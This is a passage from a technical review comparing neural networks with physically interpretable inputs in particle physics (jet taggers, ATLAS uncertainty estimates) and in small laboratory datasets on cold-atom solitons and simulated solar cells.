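Theorists have a reason to dislike both observables. An observable is infrared safe if adding a particle with almost no energy doesn't change it, and collinear safe if splitting one particle into two that move in the same direction doesn't change it. Suppose a jet consists of one particle, which splits into two that move in the same direction, each with half the energy.

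| Quantity | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Σz | 1 | 1 |
| Σz² | 1 | 0.5 |
| Number of particles | 1 | 2 |

Only the first quantity is collinear safe. The number of particles is not infrared safe either, because an extra particle of negligible energy raises it by one.

Quarks and gluons emit gluons, and in the standard calculations the probability of emission grows without limit as the gluon's energy or angle approaches zero. A second infinity, from the case with no visible emission, cancels the first only if the observable has the same value with and without such an emission. The infinities remain for unsafe observables, so Komiske and colleagues describe them as either poorly defined in these calculations or in need of extra care. They add that safe observables are less sensitive to detector noise and to the size of the detector's cells.

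The seventh observable is collinear unsafe because it uses squared momentum shares. Predictions for it therefore rely more heavily on the simulation's model of how particles form. The best safe candidate ranked 5,531st and raised the AUC only to 0.9507, so most of the gap would have remained if the search had been restricted to safe observables.

The image network is formally safe, since each pixel adds up the energies of parallel particles. Faucett and colleagues point out that matching it with safe polynomials might take formulas with as many dots as the image has pixels. The unsafe formula is a much shorter approximation.

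### Starting from mass and momentum

The six standard observables came from years of theoretical work, and many fields have no such work to draw on. The team therefore ran a second search that started with only the jet's mass and transverse momentum.

| Added observable | Safe? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9119 |
| Energetic particles at small angles | no | 0.9382 |
| Many particles at wide angles, whatever their energy | no | 0.9458 |
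| Number of occupied cells | no | 0.9476 |
| Spread around a single core | yes | 0.9487 |
| Sum of 1/z, dominated by the faintest cells | no | 0.9504 |
| Energy outside three directions | yes | 0.9523 |
| Angles between the faintest cells | no | 0.9528 |

Five additions matched the six standard observables, and seven matched the image network. The final ADO was 0.974, slightly higher than in the first search. None of the seven is a triangle formula like those in C₂ and D₂, so the two searches reached the same AUC with different observables. Four out of five candidates were unsafe, and Faucett and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain the unsafe choices.

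They compared the guided search with two alternatives. The first, a brute-force search, trained a new network for each candidate in each round, which was feasible only with a reduced list of 486 candidates. It needed six additions instead of seven, but the guided search finished before it had completed its first round. The second, a network given all 486 candidates plus mass and momentum, reached 0.9535, so even the reduced list lacked little useful information.

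The other alternative did not use the image network. It collected the pairs that the small network ranked incorrectly and chose the candidate that ranked the most pairs correctly among them. This worked well at first but never got above 0.951. Some W jets look more like quark jets than some quark jets do, and no classifier can rank those pairs correctly except by luck. The image network also misranks about two thirds of the pairs that the six-observable network misranks. A search that concentrates on such pairs therefore favors observables that contradict the best available evidence.

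### What remains hard to trace

The seven-observable network has named inputs, but it is still an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and about 183,000 parameters, so tracing a particular score still requires an attribution method. Komiske and colleagues instead used a linear classifier that adds up as many as 1,000 polynomials, each with its own coefficient. It performed about as well as image networks, but 1,000 terms are too many for a person to keep in mind. In *Power Counting Energy Flow Polynomials*, Waalewijn (2022) used theory to find polynomials that are nearly linear combinations of others. Removing them shortens the list without affecting performance.

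People must also supply the candidate observables. C₂ and D₂ are ratios of polynomials, and the search might not have found them if no one had put those ratios on the list. Faucett and colleagues suggest using symbolic regression to combine polynomials. Like sequential selection, the search can also miss a pair of observables that help only when used together.

The jets were simulated, and the simulation left out the dozens of other proton collisions that normally occur at the same moment. With an average of 50 overlapping collisions, the 2016 study found a wider gap between images (0.940) and the six observables (0.932), which one polynomial might not be enough to close.

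Faucett and colleagues conclude that physicists should use deep networks to set a benchmark and then always try to translate them into well-understood observables. They worry that a network's extra accuracy may come from artefacts of the simulation. Translation makes such artefacts easier to find, because experimenters can measure and calibrate each observable separately, but it doesn't remove them. Thaler used the second search as a case study in a later talk, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (2024), but recommended, where possible, "active interpretability", which means controlling the network's architecture and training from the start.

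### The same search on real collisions

Muons provided a test of whether an explanation found in simulation holds for real data. Muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron, usually have little activity around them when they come from a W or Z boson, but have other particles nearby when they are produced inside jets. Physicists usually summarise these surroundings in one number, isolation, which is roughly the total momentum near the muon divided by the muon's own. *Learning to Isolate Muons* (2021) found that, in simulations, networks trained on data from the detector's cells separated the two kinds of muon better than isolation did. It then used the guided search to look for the information that isolation misses.

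In *Learning to Isolate Muons in Data*, Witkowski, Nachman and Whiteson (2023) repeated this with collisions that the CMS detector recorded in 2012. Nobody knows the true origin of each recorded muon, so they trained a network to separate two mixed samples, one with 98.9 per cent of its muons from boson decays and the other with 56.0 per cent. If each kind of muon looks the same in both samples, the best possible network for this task ranks muons in the same order as the best one trained on true labels.

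The gap between isolation and the full information was real, and a single polynomial could again close it, but the search had not picked that polynomial in simulation. Witkowski and colleagues take this as a reason to train on data. The later study also added information from charged-particle tracks, so the simulation may not be the only cause of the difference. Even so, a physicist who had relied on the earlier polynomial to explain what distinguishes real muons would have had the wrong formula.

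The search has been less successful on other kinds of jets. In *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets*, Faucett, Hsu and Whiteson (2022) simulated jets in which some of the particles are invisible dark matter. A network given 15 standard observables had an AUC up to 0.040 below that of a network given the jet's particles, about 15 times the gap for W jets. Adding one polynomial improved the results in each of the four cases they searched, but adding a second brought no significant gain. In another case the two networks had almost the same AUC, 0.808 and 0.806, but ordered 16 per cent of pairs differently. *Resolving Extreme Jet Substructure* (2022) applied the search to jets with many cores, where networks given the particles also generally did better than the standard observables.

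### Newer jet networks

The best jet networks now take lists of particles instead of images, and researchers have recently looked for the standard observables inside them. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) fitted linear regressions to such a network's internal values. After one layer, the regressions predicted jet mass with an R² of 0.974, but N-subjettiness ratios became predictable only gradually over later layers. These results show that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

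The study also tested a small part of the network on its own. In three ranges of jet mass, this part had AUCs of 0.850 to 0.870, against 0.921 to 0.950 for the whole network. The paper reports that it retains 91 to 92 per cent of the whole network's performance. Measured from 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, it retains only 80 to 83 per cent, so a sizeable part of the network's performance remains unexplained.

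*Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) makes a stronger claim. It applies three explanation methods to three networks and concludes that all three networks have rediscovered the standard observables. For one task, it cites a correlation of about 0.65 between a network's output and the N-subjettiness ratio as evidence that the two approach "functional equivalence". That correlation leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Faucett and colleagues' small network ordered 97 per cent of pairs the same way as the image network, and they still reported missing information.

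Energy flow polynomials are also still in use. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026) uses about 1,000 of them to probe what a network has learned, but finds it better in practice to work with a much smaller subset. *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a set of 980 inputs, nearly all of them polynomials, for finding unusual collisions. Each of those inputs has a definition, but there are far too many to follow.

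Other physicists still test small sets of observables directly. For semi-visible jets, *Hunting the Unseen* (2026) compares image and tree-based networks with a network of 12,865 parameters on 15 observables, to see whether the larger networks use information that the observables lack. *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks* (2026) retrains decision trees on different sets of observables for separating quark jets from gluon jets. Other observables, such as how unevenly the particles share the momentum, contain most of the information that the number of particles provides. In jets with high transverse momentum, however, the number of particles provides more information that the other observables lack, so which observables a classifier can omit depends on the jets' transverse momentum.

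## Accuracy and uncertainty of top quark taggers at ATLAS

Physicists train jet networks on simulated collisions but use them on real ones. A network that relies on details the simulation gets wrong will do worse on real jets than on simulated ones. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, examined both accuracy and sensitivity to such errors in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024). The study compared one network that takes 15 physical inputs with five networks that take raw inputs.

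A top tagger is a network that separates top quark jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, which often decays into two more quarks. Each of the three quarks produces a spray of particles, and if the top quark is moving fast, the sprays merge into one jet with three cores.

### The six taggers

ATLAS trained the networks on about 9 million simulated jets and tested them on 3.8 million, with equal numbers of top and background jets. The simulation modelled the detector in detail, and the jets had transverse momenta from 350 GeV to about 5 TeV.

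The 15 physical inputs are high-level observables of the kind used for W jets. Four are N-subjettiness values for one to four axes. Seven are energy correlation functions or combinations of them, including C₂ and D₂. The other four measure how the jet splits and spreads. Various ATLAS analyses still use a very similar network, according to *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (Greif, 2026), a thesis that covers Greif's work on the study.

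The raw-input networks use up to 80 particles per jet. Three of them receive seven numbers for each particle: two for its direction, its momentum and energy, its shares of the jet's momentum and energy, and its distance from the jet's axis. The plain network takes all 560 numbers as one list. The particle flow network applies the same small network to every particle and adds up the results, so the order of the particles doesn't matter. ParticleNet links each particle to its nearest neighbours and compares them in pairs.

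The energy flow network works like the particle flow network, but it uses only direction and momentum and gives low-momentum particles little weight. ResNet 50, a network designed for photographs, takes a 64-by-64-pixel image as input.

| Tagger | Parameters | AUC | Rejection, keeping 50% of top jets | Rejection, keeping 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParticleNet | 765,000 | 0.9614 | 155.8 | 20.6 |
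| Particle flow network | 755,000 | 0.9502 | 92.7 | 14.6 |
| Plain network | 877,000 | 0.9447 | 73.0 | 12.5 |
| 15 quantities | 133,000 | 0.9374 | 47.2 | 10.4 |
| Energy flow network | 959,000 | 0.894 | 23.8 | 5.7 |
| ResNet 50 | 1,500,000 | 0.872 | 18.4 | 4.6 |

A background rejection of 47.2 means that one background jet in 47.2 passes. At the threshold that keeps half the top jets, the 15-quantity tagger passes 212 of every 10,000 background jets and ParticleNet passes 64, a threefold difference. The corresponding AUC gap is 0.024, but AUC averages over all thresholds, while an analysis normally uses one.

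Most of ParticleNet's advantage over the 15-quantity tagger in the table comes from how it processes the particles. The plain network has the same type of architecture as the 15-quantity tagger but is larger, and its rejection is 1.5 times as high. ParticleNet uses the same seven numbers per particle as the plain network, and its rejection is 2.1 times as high as the plain network's. ParticleNet is slower, taking 143 milliseconds for a batch of 256 jets, compared with 3 for the 15-quantity tagger.

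The 15 quantities become less useful as jets get faster and their cores move closer together. The raw-input taggers instead do best at transverse momenta of 1 to 2 TeV. Greif says the reason isn't fully understood, but suggests it may be that the training data contained the most jets in that range.

### Why two raw-input networks lost to 15 quantities

Since ATLAS computed the 15 quantities from the same particles, the energy flow network and ResNet 50 must have discarded useful information or failed to learn from it.

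By design, the energy flow network weights particles in a way that makes it infrared and collinear safe, so it largely ignores those with the lowest energy. Greif concludes that these particles carry a lot of information about whether a jet came from a top quark. Consistent with this, the particle flow network, which has a very similar structure but no such weighting, reaches an AUC of 0.950, compared with 0.894 for the energy flow network.

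Safety is a less convincing explanation for why the energy flow network did worse than the tagger built on the 15 quantities. N-subjettiness and the energy correlation functions are themselves safe, so that tagger also ignores most of the information in faint particles. ATLAS adds that neither network had fallen behind in earlier studies with a simplified detector simulation. The energy flow network had the same constraint in those studies, so the detector or the training probably contributed to its poor result.

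ATLAS suspects that sorting particles into a uniform grid of pixels for ResNet 50 may distort the jet, because the cells of the real calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy, vary in size. This problem would not appear in a simplified simulation with uniform cells.

The grid is also coarse for high-momentum jets. It spans 4 units of angle, and each pixel is 0.0625 wide. The decay products of a top quark with a mass of 173 GeV and a transverse momentum of 2 TeV are roughly 2 × 173/2,000, or 0.17, apart, which is less than three pixels. At 5 TeV they are about one pixel apart. The other raw-input networks don't lose this angular detail because they receive each particle's measured direction.

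The guided search that Faucett and colleagues used on W jets copies an image network. On ATLAS's simulated top jets, an image network would be the worst of the six taggers to copy.

### Estimating uncertainty by altering the jets

ATLAS estimated each tagger's systematic uncertainty by keeping the trained network fixed and testing it on altered jets. The change in background rejection shows how much a similar error in the simulation could affect the tagger's performance. This test measures robustness directly and does not require real collisions.

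| Possible error in the simulation | What ATLAS changed |
|---|---|
| False or missed particle tracks | Dropped some charged particles |
| Biased track momentum | Shifted the momentum of charged particles |
| Calorimeter energy scale | Moved energies up or down together |
| Calorimeter resolution | Added random noise to energies and positions |
| Formation of top jets | Replaced the program Pythia with Herwig |
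| Formation of background jets | Switched between models within Herwig and within Sherpa |
| Approximations in the calculation | Halved and doubled two arbitrary energy scales |

Separate measurements determine the size of the detector changes. For the energy scale, physicists match isolated tracks to energy deposits in the calorimeter, then compare the ratio of calorimeter energy to track momentum in real and simulated data. The average difference determines how far ATLAS shifts the energies.

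The programs in the lower rows simulate the parton shower, in which quarks and gluons emit more gluons, and hadronisation, in which these turn into observable particles. No exact calculation of either exists. For top jets, ATLAS found the threshold that keeps half of the jets simulated with Pythia, then the threshold that keeps half of the jets simulated with Herwig. If the first threshold lets through 100 background jets and the second lets through 125, the rejection is 20 per cent lower at the second threshold, and ATLAS takes that difference as the uncertainty.

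ATLAS combined the separate uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root, so the largest source mostly determines the total. With a 20 per cent uncertainty from theory and 5 per cent from the detector, the total is 20.6 per cent. For all the taggers, theory contributed more uncertainty than the detector, and the modelling of the shower and hadronisation was the largest source in most momentum ranges.

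The breakdown separates a tagger's uncertainty by cause, which is possible even for a network that takes raw inputs. ATLAS did not use attribution methods to trace individual predictions.

The method ignores cases in which the detector merges two particles or splits one. Above 1.5 TeV, ATLAS had to reuse the largest top-jet modelling uncertainty found at lower momenta. Two programs may also agree and both be wrong, so the difference between them is not a strict limit on the error.

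### The most accurate taggers had the largest uncertainties

ATLAS published the total uncertainties as a graph without listing the values. ParticleNet has the largest total uncertainty and the energy flow network the smallest, with the plain network and the particle flow network in between. ATLAS concludes that accuracy and uncertainty are strongly correlated. ResNet 50 is the exception, with a large uncertainty and the lowest background rejection.

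This comparison doesn't include the 15-quantity tagger. ATLAS calculated that tagger's uncertainty separately, for the share of top jets it keeps instead of the background it rejects. The study therefore does not show whether physical inputs made a tagger more robust than raw inputs did. The correlation comes from five raw-input networks, and one of them doesn't follow it.

The separate calculation checked the method against real data. Physicists can collect fairly pure samples of top jets from events with two top quarks. They identify one top quark from the electron or muon it produces, then examine the jet on the other side. The scale factor is the share of these jets that pass the tagger in real data divided by the share that pass in simulation. Greif reports that it was consistently below 1, so the tagger kept a smaller share of top jets in real data than in simulation. The estimated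 uncertainty was large enough to cover the difference in every momentum range. This check supports the method for the tagger that uses the 15 quantities, but ATLAS did not repeat it for the other five taggers.

Some correlation between rejection and uncertainty would appear even among equally sensitive taggers. Suppose the background scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the top-jet scores follow the same curve, shifted to the right. If Herwig moves the top-jet curve left by 0.1, the threshold that keeps half the top jets also moves left by 0.1. A rejection of 23.8 then drops to 19.3, a loss of 19 per cent, while a rejection of 155.8 drops to 118, a loss of 24 per cent. The second loss is larger because the threshold lies further out, where the background curve falls proportionally faster. ATLAS describes ParticleNet as much more sensitive to these models than the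 energy flow network, so this effect probably explains only part of the gap.

### When uncertainty cancels the gain in accuracy

Whether the extra uncertainty matters depends on the analysis. A simple measure of how clearly a signal stands out is

significance = S / √(B + (dB)²),

where S is the number of signal jets kept, B is the number of background jets kept and dB is the uncertainty in B. The first term under the root accounts for random fluctuations.

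In this illustration, only the rejections come from ATLAS. The assumed values are 10,000 background jets before tagging, 50 signal jets kept by each tagger and a 10 per cent uncertainty on the 15-quantity tagger's background. The uncertainties in the table are also assumed.

| Tagger | Background kept | Assumed uncertainty | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 quantities | 212 | 10% | 1.9 |
| ParticleNet | 64 | 10% | 4.9 |
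| ParticleNet | 64 | 20% | 3.3 |
| ParticleNet | 64 | 38% | 1.9 |
| Energy flow network | 420 | 0% | 2.4 |

For the 15 quantities, the sum under the root is 212 + 21.2², or 661. ParticleNet, with a background of 64, loses its advantage only if dB exceeds √(661 − 64), or about 24.4, which is 38 per cent of its background. The energy flow network beats the 15 quantities only if its uncertainty is below about 4 per cent, so its robustness does little to make up for its low rejection here.

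The break-even point depends on the amount of data. With the same percentages but only 1,000 background jets, ParticleNet could have an uncertainty of up to 68 per cent and still keep its lead. With a million jets, the limit is 33 per cent, because random fluctuations hardly matter. Greif similarly notes that a search with few events may benefit most from the highest rejection, while a precise measurement with many events may do better with a more robust tagger.

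Real analyses usually estimate the background from collision data, so the tagger's uncertainty matters mainly for the number of signal jets, which this formula treats as exact. ATLAS also points out that a scale factor can account for accuracy lost on real data but cannot restore it.

### Physical quantities in a later comparison

Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging*, did include physical quantities. They trained taggers on jets simulated with Pythia and measured how much the AUC changed on jets simulated with Herwig. The most complex networks were the most accurate, but their AUC changed the most. Energy flow networks and single observables, such as how widely a jet's momentum spreads, were less accurate, but their AUC changed less.

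Simply counting particles separated quark jets from gluon jets with a better combination of accuracy and robustness than energy flow networks alone. The count is not infrared safe, so robustness in this test did not require infrared safety. For top jets, some taggers had nearly the same AUC but very different robustness, which is a good reason to choose the simpler one. The study left out the detector and tested observables one at a time, so its results don't show how a network with 15 of them would compare with ParticleNet.

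Gambhir and colleagues also tested whether robustness improves a final measurement. They used a large and a small particle flow network, both trained on Pythia, to estimate the share of quark jets in a mixture made with Herwig. They then corrected the estimates with other networks that had learned the difference between the two programs.

| True share | Network | First estimate | After correction |
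|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Large | 29.6% | 52.9 ± 0.6% |
| 50% | Small | 33.6% | 47.8 ± 1.7% |
| 25% | Large | 12.5% | 30.5 ± 0.6% |
| 25% | Small | 15.7% | 26.8 ± 1.3% |

They call the small network unbiased after correction and the large one biased. The results for the 25 per cent mixture support this. For the 50 per cent mixture, the error is 2.2 percentage points for the small network and 2.9 for the large one, and they are classified differently largely because the small network's estimate has a wider margin of error. Each correcting network was the same size as its tagger, so the improvement may come partly from a better correction.

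### Newer taggers on real collisions

ATLAS and CMS, the other large general-purpose experiment, have since moved further towards raw inputs. For jets from bottom quarks, ATLAS replaced a network that relied largely on quantities designed by experts with GN2, a transformer that takes low-level measurements of tracks. According to Greif, this improved the rejection of light-quark jets by roughly a factor of five in simulation. The gap between simulation and data also grew, as did the uncertainties on the scale factors.

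Physicists on both experiments accept this because one of their main goals is to observe pairs of Higgs bosons, which are so rare that random fluctuations limit the search. According to Greif, GN2 improved the expected sensitivity by up to 30 per cent in the searches that depend most on identifying bottom quarks.

*Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026) reports the CMS Collaboration's calibration of a transformer that recognises Higgs bosons decaying to four quarks through two W bosons. The scale factors are between 0.9 and 1.0, with uncertainties of 7 to 23 per cent. No similar kind of jet is abundant enough to calibrate on, so CMS divided each jet into smaller ones and used the pattern of radiation inside them to correct the simulation. The uncertainties apply to the signal kept, so they are not comparable with the 38 per cent in the example. The results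 do show that a powerful raw-input tagger can work nearly as well on real jets as in simulation.

Bottom-quark jets are easier to calibrate because top quarks supply so many of them. ATLAS measures the tagging efficiency in a sample of top-pair events that is about 90 per cent pure, according to *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025). Using newer collision data, *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) finds statistical uncertainties from 0.5 per cent to around 10 per cent, depending on the jet's momentum and tagging score. It still estimates the modelling uncertainty by comparing Pythia with Herwig.

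Modelling the shower remains a problem for separating quark jets from gluon jets. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) finds that it contributes the largest theoretical uncertainty to ATLAS's scale factors. The paper cites measurements of a related quantity, the number of smaller jets within a jet, in which simulations and data differed by more than 50 per cent. A physically meaningful input can therefore be simulated as badly as a raw one, though physicists can at least measure it and see the error.

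### Attempts to reduce the uncertainty

Ordinary scale factors apply only at chosen thresholds on the tagger's output. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (2025) instead shifts the simulated outputs to make their whole distribution match the data, so the same correction works at every threshold. This makes the simulation more realistic but does not make the tagger more robust.

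Gambhir and colleagues tried to improve the tagger by training small networks to reproduce a large network's scores. This improved many of the small networks, but none combined accuracy and robustness better than the best conventionally trained taggers.

The ATLAS Collaboration released its original and altered jets in *ATLAS top tagging open data set with systematic uncertainties* (2024) so that others could work on the problem. *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (2026) used them in a study of networks that store information about the physics separately from information about errors in the simulation. A cleaner separation did not reliably make the resulting measurements less biased. The top-jet test used the original jets and five versions with altered detector measurements, so it did not address the shower and hadronisation models, which caused most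 of the uncertainty in the ATLAS comparison.

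## Small laboratory datasets from cold atoms and solar cells

ATLAS could simulate millions of jets, and with that much data the best taggers using raw inputs outperformed those using the 15 physical quantities. Many laboratories have only a few thousand labelled examples. Two studies from 2026, one on cold atoms and one on solar cells, compared raw and physical inputs on datasets of roughly that size, and the models using physical inputs performed better in both. However, those models were not neural networks, so the type of model may explain some of the difference.

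### Solitons and the shapes fitted to them

A Bose-Einstein condensate is a gas so cold that a single quantum wave describes almost all of its atoms. If the atoms repel one another, the gas can carry a dark soliton, a narrow dip in density that keeps its shape as it moves because the repulsion offsets the dip's ordinary tendency to spread.

Physicists photograph the shadow that a cloud of cold atoms casts in laser light. Different disturbances in the cloud can look like similar dark stripes in these images. Spielman and Zwolak (2026), in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, trained models to distinguish three kinds of disturbance. A longitudinal soliton appears as a straight stripe across the whole cloud. A partial excitation appears as a stripe that is much darker in the top or bottom half. A vortex, around which the gas circulates, appears as a lopsided stripe.

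The images come from *Dark Solitons in Bose-Einstein Condensates*, in which Fritsch, Guo and colleagues (2022) published more than 16,000 experimental images of rubidium condensates. People sorted 5,378 of them by hand, and 3,212 of those showed exactly one disturbance. Spielman and Zwolak dropped 121 images of tilted stripes, which left 2,229 longitudinal solitons, 796 partial excitations and only 66 vortices. They trained on about four fifths of these images and tested on the rest.

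The raw input is a picture of 164 by 132 pixels, or 21,648 numbers. To get physical inputs, the team adds up each column of pixels, subtracts the smooth profile of an undisturbed cloud and fits the remaining dip with a curve proportional to

−A exp(−u²/2) (1 − au² + bu), where u = (x − x_c)/σ.

The parameter A is the depth of the dip, x_c is its position and σ is its width. The parameter a is the height of the shoulders of denser gas on both sides, and b is the difference between them. Separate fits to the top and bottom halves of the cloud give ten numbers, which make up most of the model's 14 inputs.

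The model is an explainable boosting machine. Like the landslide network, it sums one curve per input and a few functions of pairs of inputs. It builds these functions from many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

### Reading one classification

The machine computes a score for each type of disturbance. The numbers in this example are invented, but the effects of depth have the same direction as in the published curves.

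| Term | Longitudinal | Partial | Vortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Deep dip in the top half | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Shallow dip in the bottom half | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Nearly equal shoulders | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Position of the dip | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score | −1.0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |

The model turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. The partial excitation gets 99 per cent. A physicist can see that the difference in depth between the halves decided the classification, and can also work out what a deeper dip at the bottom would have changed. If that row became 1.0, −2.0 and 0.2, the scores would be 1.0, 0.0 and −2.8, and the model would call the image a longitudinal soliton with 72 per cent probability.

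### Labels made from the inputs

The next table shows the share of each type that each model found. Balanced accuracy is the average of the three shares, so the 66 vortices count as much as the 2,229 longitudinal solitons.

| Model | Longitudinal | Partial | Vortex | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine, fitted quantities | 97% | 95% | 85% | 92.2% |
| The same, with extra vortex images | 98% | 92% | 93% | 94.3% |
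| Simple convolutional network, average of 10 runs | 96% | 77% | 62% | 78.3% |
| Convolutional network designed for solitons, best run | 96% | 80% | 85% | 87.0% |

The vortex figures are based on very few images, 13 in the first row and 27 in the others. With 27 images, the difference between 93 and 85 per cent is only two vortices. The extra images are transformed copies of existing ones, and the size of the test set is consistent with the data having been split after the copying, so a test vortex may have a near-copy in the training data. The partial excitations are firmer evidence, since the boosting machine found about 146 of 159 and the better network about 127.

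A more serious problem is where the labels came from. People decided whether an image showed a single disturbance, but a program assigned its type. Guo, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining machine learning with physics*, describe the program's rules, which use the same kind of fits to the top and bottom halves:

1. If the dip is more than 1.57 times as deep in one half as in the other, the excitation is partial.
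2. If the asymmetry of the shoulders differs enough between the halves, it is a vortex.
3. If the dip's position hardly shifts between the halves, it is a longitudinal soliton.
4. A looser version of the second rule picks up more vortices, and the program labels the rest as tilted.

Anyone with the fitted numbers could apply these rules and score close to 100 per cent without machine learning. The first rule suits an additive model because it can be written as log A_top − log A_bottom > 0.45, where the left side is a sum of two curves. The convolutional networks had to learn both the fitting procedure and the rules from pixels. The ocean regimes were also calculated from known quantities, but the ocean network received substitutes for them, whereas the boosting machine received the fitted numbers themselves.

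Spielman and Zwolak infer that the model reasons correctly because its curves agree with the physics, but a model that followed the labelling rules would produce the same curves. They also cite the flat curve for the dip's position in the bottom half as evidence that the model ignores an irrelevant input. But the rules use the shift in position between the halves, mainly to separate the tilted stripes, which the team had removed. A curve for one position alone cannot show whether that shift matters.

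Fritsch and colleagues warn that the labels other than "longitudinal soliton" are of lower quality, because the program was meant mainly to keep other excitations out of that class. Some of the networks' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. A fairer test would have physicists classify the test images by eye.

### Other features and another network

Schug, Yerramreddy and colleagues (2023) found a closer result in an earlier comparison on the same three types. *Extending Explainable Boosting Machines to Scientific Image Data* reports these overall accuracies.

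| Model | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine | Fitted quantities | 87.4% |
| Boosting machine | Fitted quantities and wavelet features | 92.8% |
| Simple convolutional network | Pixels | 86.9% |
| Network built on an autoencoder | Pixels | 91.9% |

The best boosting machine and the best network differ by less than one percentage point, so the ranking depends on which features and which network are compared. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images, which gives the classifier a better starting point than random weights. The autoencoder network found 97 per cent of the vortices, but only 62 per cent of its vortex classifications were right. The 2026 study did not include the autoencoder network.

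Using fitted quantities alone, the 2023 boosting machine found 2 per cent of the vortices, compared with 85 per cent in 2026. This is probably because the earlier fits described the whole stripe, while the later ones described its two halves separately, as the labelling rules require.

The wavelet features measure how strongly each quarter of the region around the stripe responds to a filter. The boosting machine's pair functions suggested that the ratios between quarters mattered. Schug and colleagues added those ratios, which raised accuracy on wavelet features alone from 84.8 to 88.0 per cent.

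Neither soliton study trained a neural network on the fitted quantities, so their results cannot show how much of the boosting machine's performance comes from its inputs and how much from its trees.

### A deep network and a linear model on the same pixels

Spielman and Zwolak's other task does isolate the effect of model type. To measure density, physicists divide a photograph of the atoms by one of the laser light alone. Dust in the apparatus produces interference rings that drift between the two exposures, so the division leaves false patterns. To correct for this, a model predicts the light behind the atoms from the light around them.

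The linear method describes each photograph as a weighted sum of template images, which a physicist can inspect. The first template is essentially the average beam, and the second shows a diffraction ring. Two versions of the method worked best with 37 and 24 templates, respectively. A deep network using the same pixels reduced the error on held-out photographs only slightly, after the team had tried more than 100 combinations of settings. The team had no separate test set, so choosing among so many settings may have made the network's error look slightly lower than it would be on new photographs.

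Spielman and Zwolak find the linear method easier to use in daily laboratory work and would reserve the network for experiments that study small pixel-by-pixel fluctuations. The linear method loses little accuracy here, even though its inputs are raw.

### Diagnosing simulated solar cells

Sarker and Imtiaz (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning diagnosis of degradation mechanisms in lead-free RbSn0.5Ge0.5I3 solar cells*, avoided circular labels. The cells they studied use a perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light well, with tin and germanium in place of toxic lead. Nobody has reported building such a cell, so all the training data are simulated.

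The team degraded one or two properties of each simulated cell and used a model to identify them. The six faults are defects in the bulk of the absorber, defects at each of its two interfaces, a barrier at the back contact, low charge mobility and parasitic resistance. A seventh class is "healthy". The labels come from the simulation's settings and the inputs from its output, so the labels are not defined in terms of the inputs.

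The inputs come from electrical curves at five temperatures and five light intensities:

- Six describe the response to temperature, including the activation energy and how straight the voltage curve is.
- Five describe the response to light, including the ideality factor and the curvature of the voltage curve.
- Four describe the cell under standard conditions: its open-circuit voltage, short-circuit current, fill factor and efficiency.

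The open-circuit voltage is the voltage when no current flows. It falls linearly with temperature, and extending the line back to absolute zero gives the activation energy. If the voltage is 0.69 V at 300 K and 0.52 V at 400 K, it falls by 1.7 mV per kelvin and would reach 1.20 V at 0 K. The activation energy is then 1.20 electronvolts, equal to the absorber's band gap. An activation energy below the band gap points to losses at an interface.

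The ideality factor measures how fast the voltage rises with the natural logarithm of the light intensity, in units of 26 mV at room temperature. If the voltage rises by 89 mV when the light becomes ten times as intense, the ideality factor is 89/(26 × 2.3), or about 1.5. The fill factor is the cell's maximum power divided by the product of its open-circuit voltage and short-circuit current.

The metric is macro F1. For one fault, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's diagnoses of that fault that are right and R is the share of affected cells that it finds. If 8 of 12 diagnoses are right and 10 cells have the fault, P is 0.67, R is 0.8 and F1 is 0.73. Macro F1 averages F1 over the seven classes.

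### Inputs and model type, varied separately

Sarker and Imtiaz trained every model on the same 1,992 cells and tested it on the same 298. XGBoost, a standard program for boosted decision trees, is the only model that is not a neural network.

| Inputs | XGBoost | Ordinary network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 physical features | 0.935 | 0.915 | – |
| 33 raw measurements | 0.855 | 0.863 | 0.848 |
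| 13 raw measurements | 0.811 | – | 0.857 |
| Raw curves and physical features | – | – | 0.880 |

Trees score 0.935 with physical features, and the ordinary network scores 0.863 with raw measurements, each the best result for its type of input. Most of this 0.072 gap comes from the inputs, since giving the network physical features raises its score by 0.052. Switching from the network to trees adds the other 0.020. On raw measurements, trees score 0.008 less than the network, so they gain more from physical features than the network does.

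The team computed the features from the 33 raw measurements, so by the data processing inequality the best attainable score from the measurements is at least as high as the best from the features. The shortfall therefore comes from what the network fails to learn. Giving the convolutional network the features as well raises its score from 0.848 to 0.880, a little over a third of the way to 0.935. The ordinary network scores higher with the features alone, so the combined network still uses the information in its inputs poorly.

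In the solar-cell study, the physical features worked well only with a model that could combine them flexibly. Logistic regression on the 15 features scored 0.698, barely above the 0.687 of a set of hand-written rules with calibrated thresholds. The best model, XGBoost, cannot be read directly. The best model in the soliton study was readable, but the solar-cell study did not test an explainable boosting machine.

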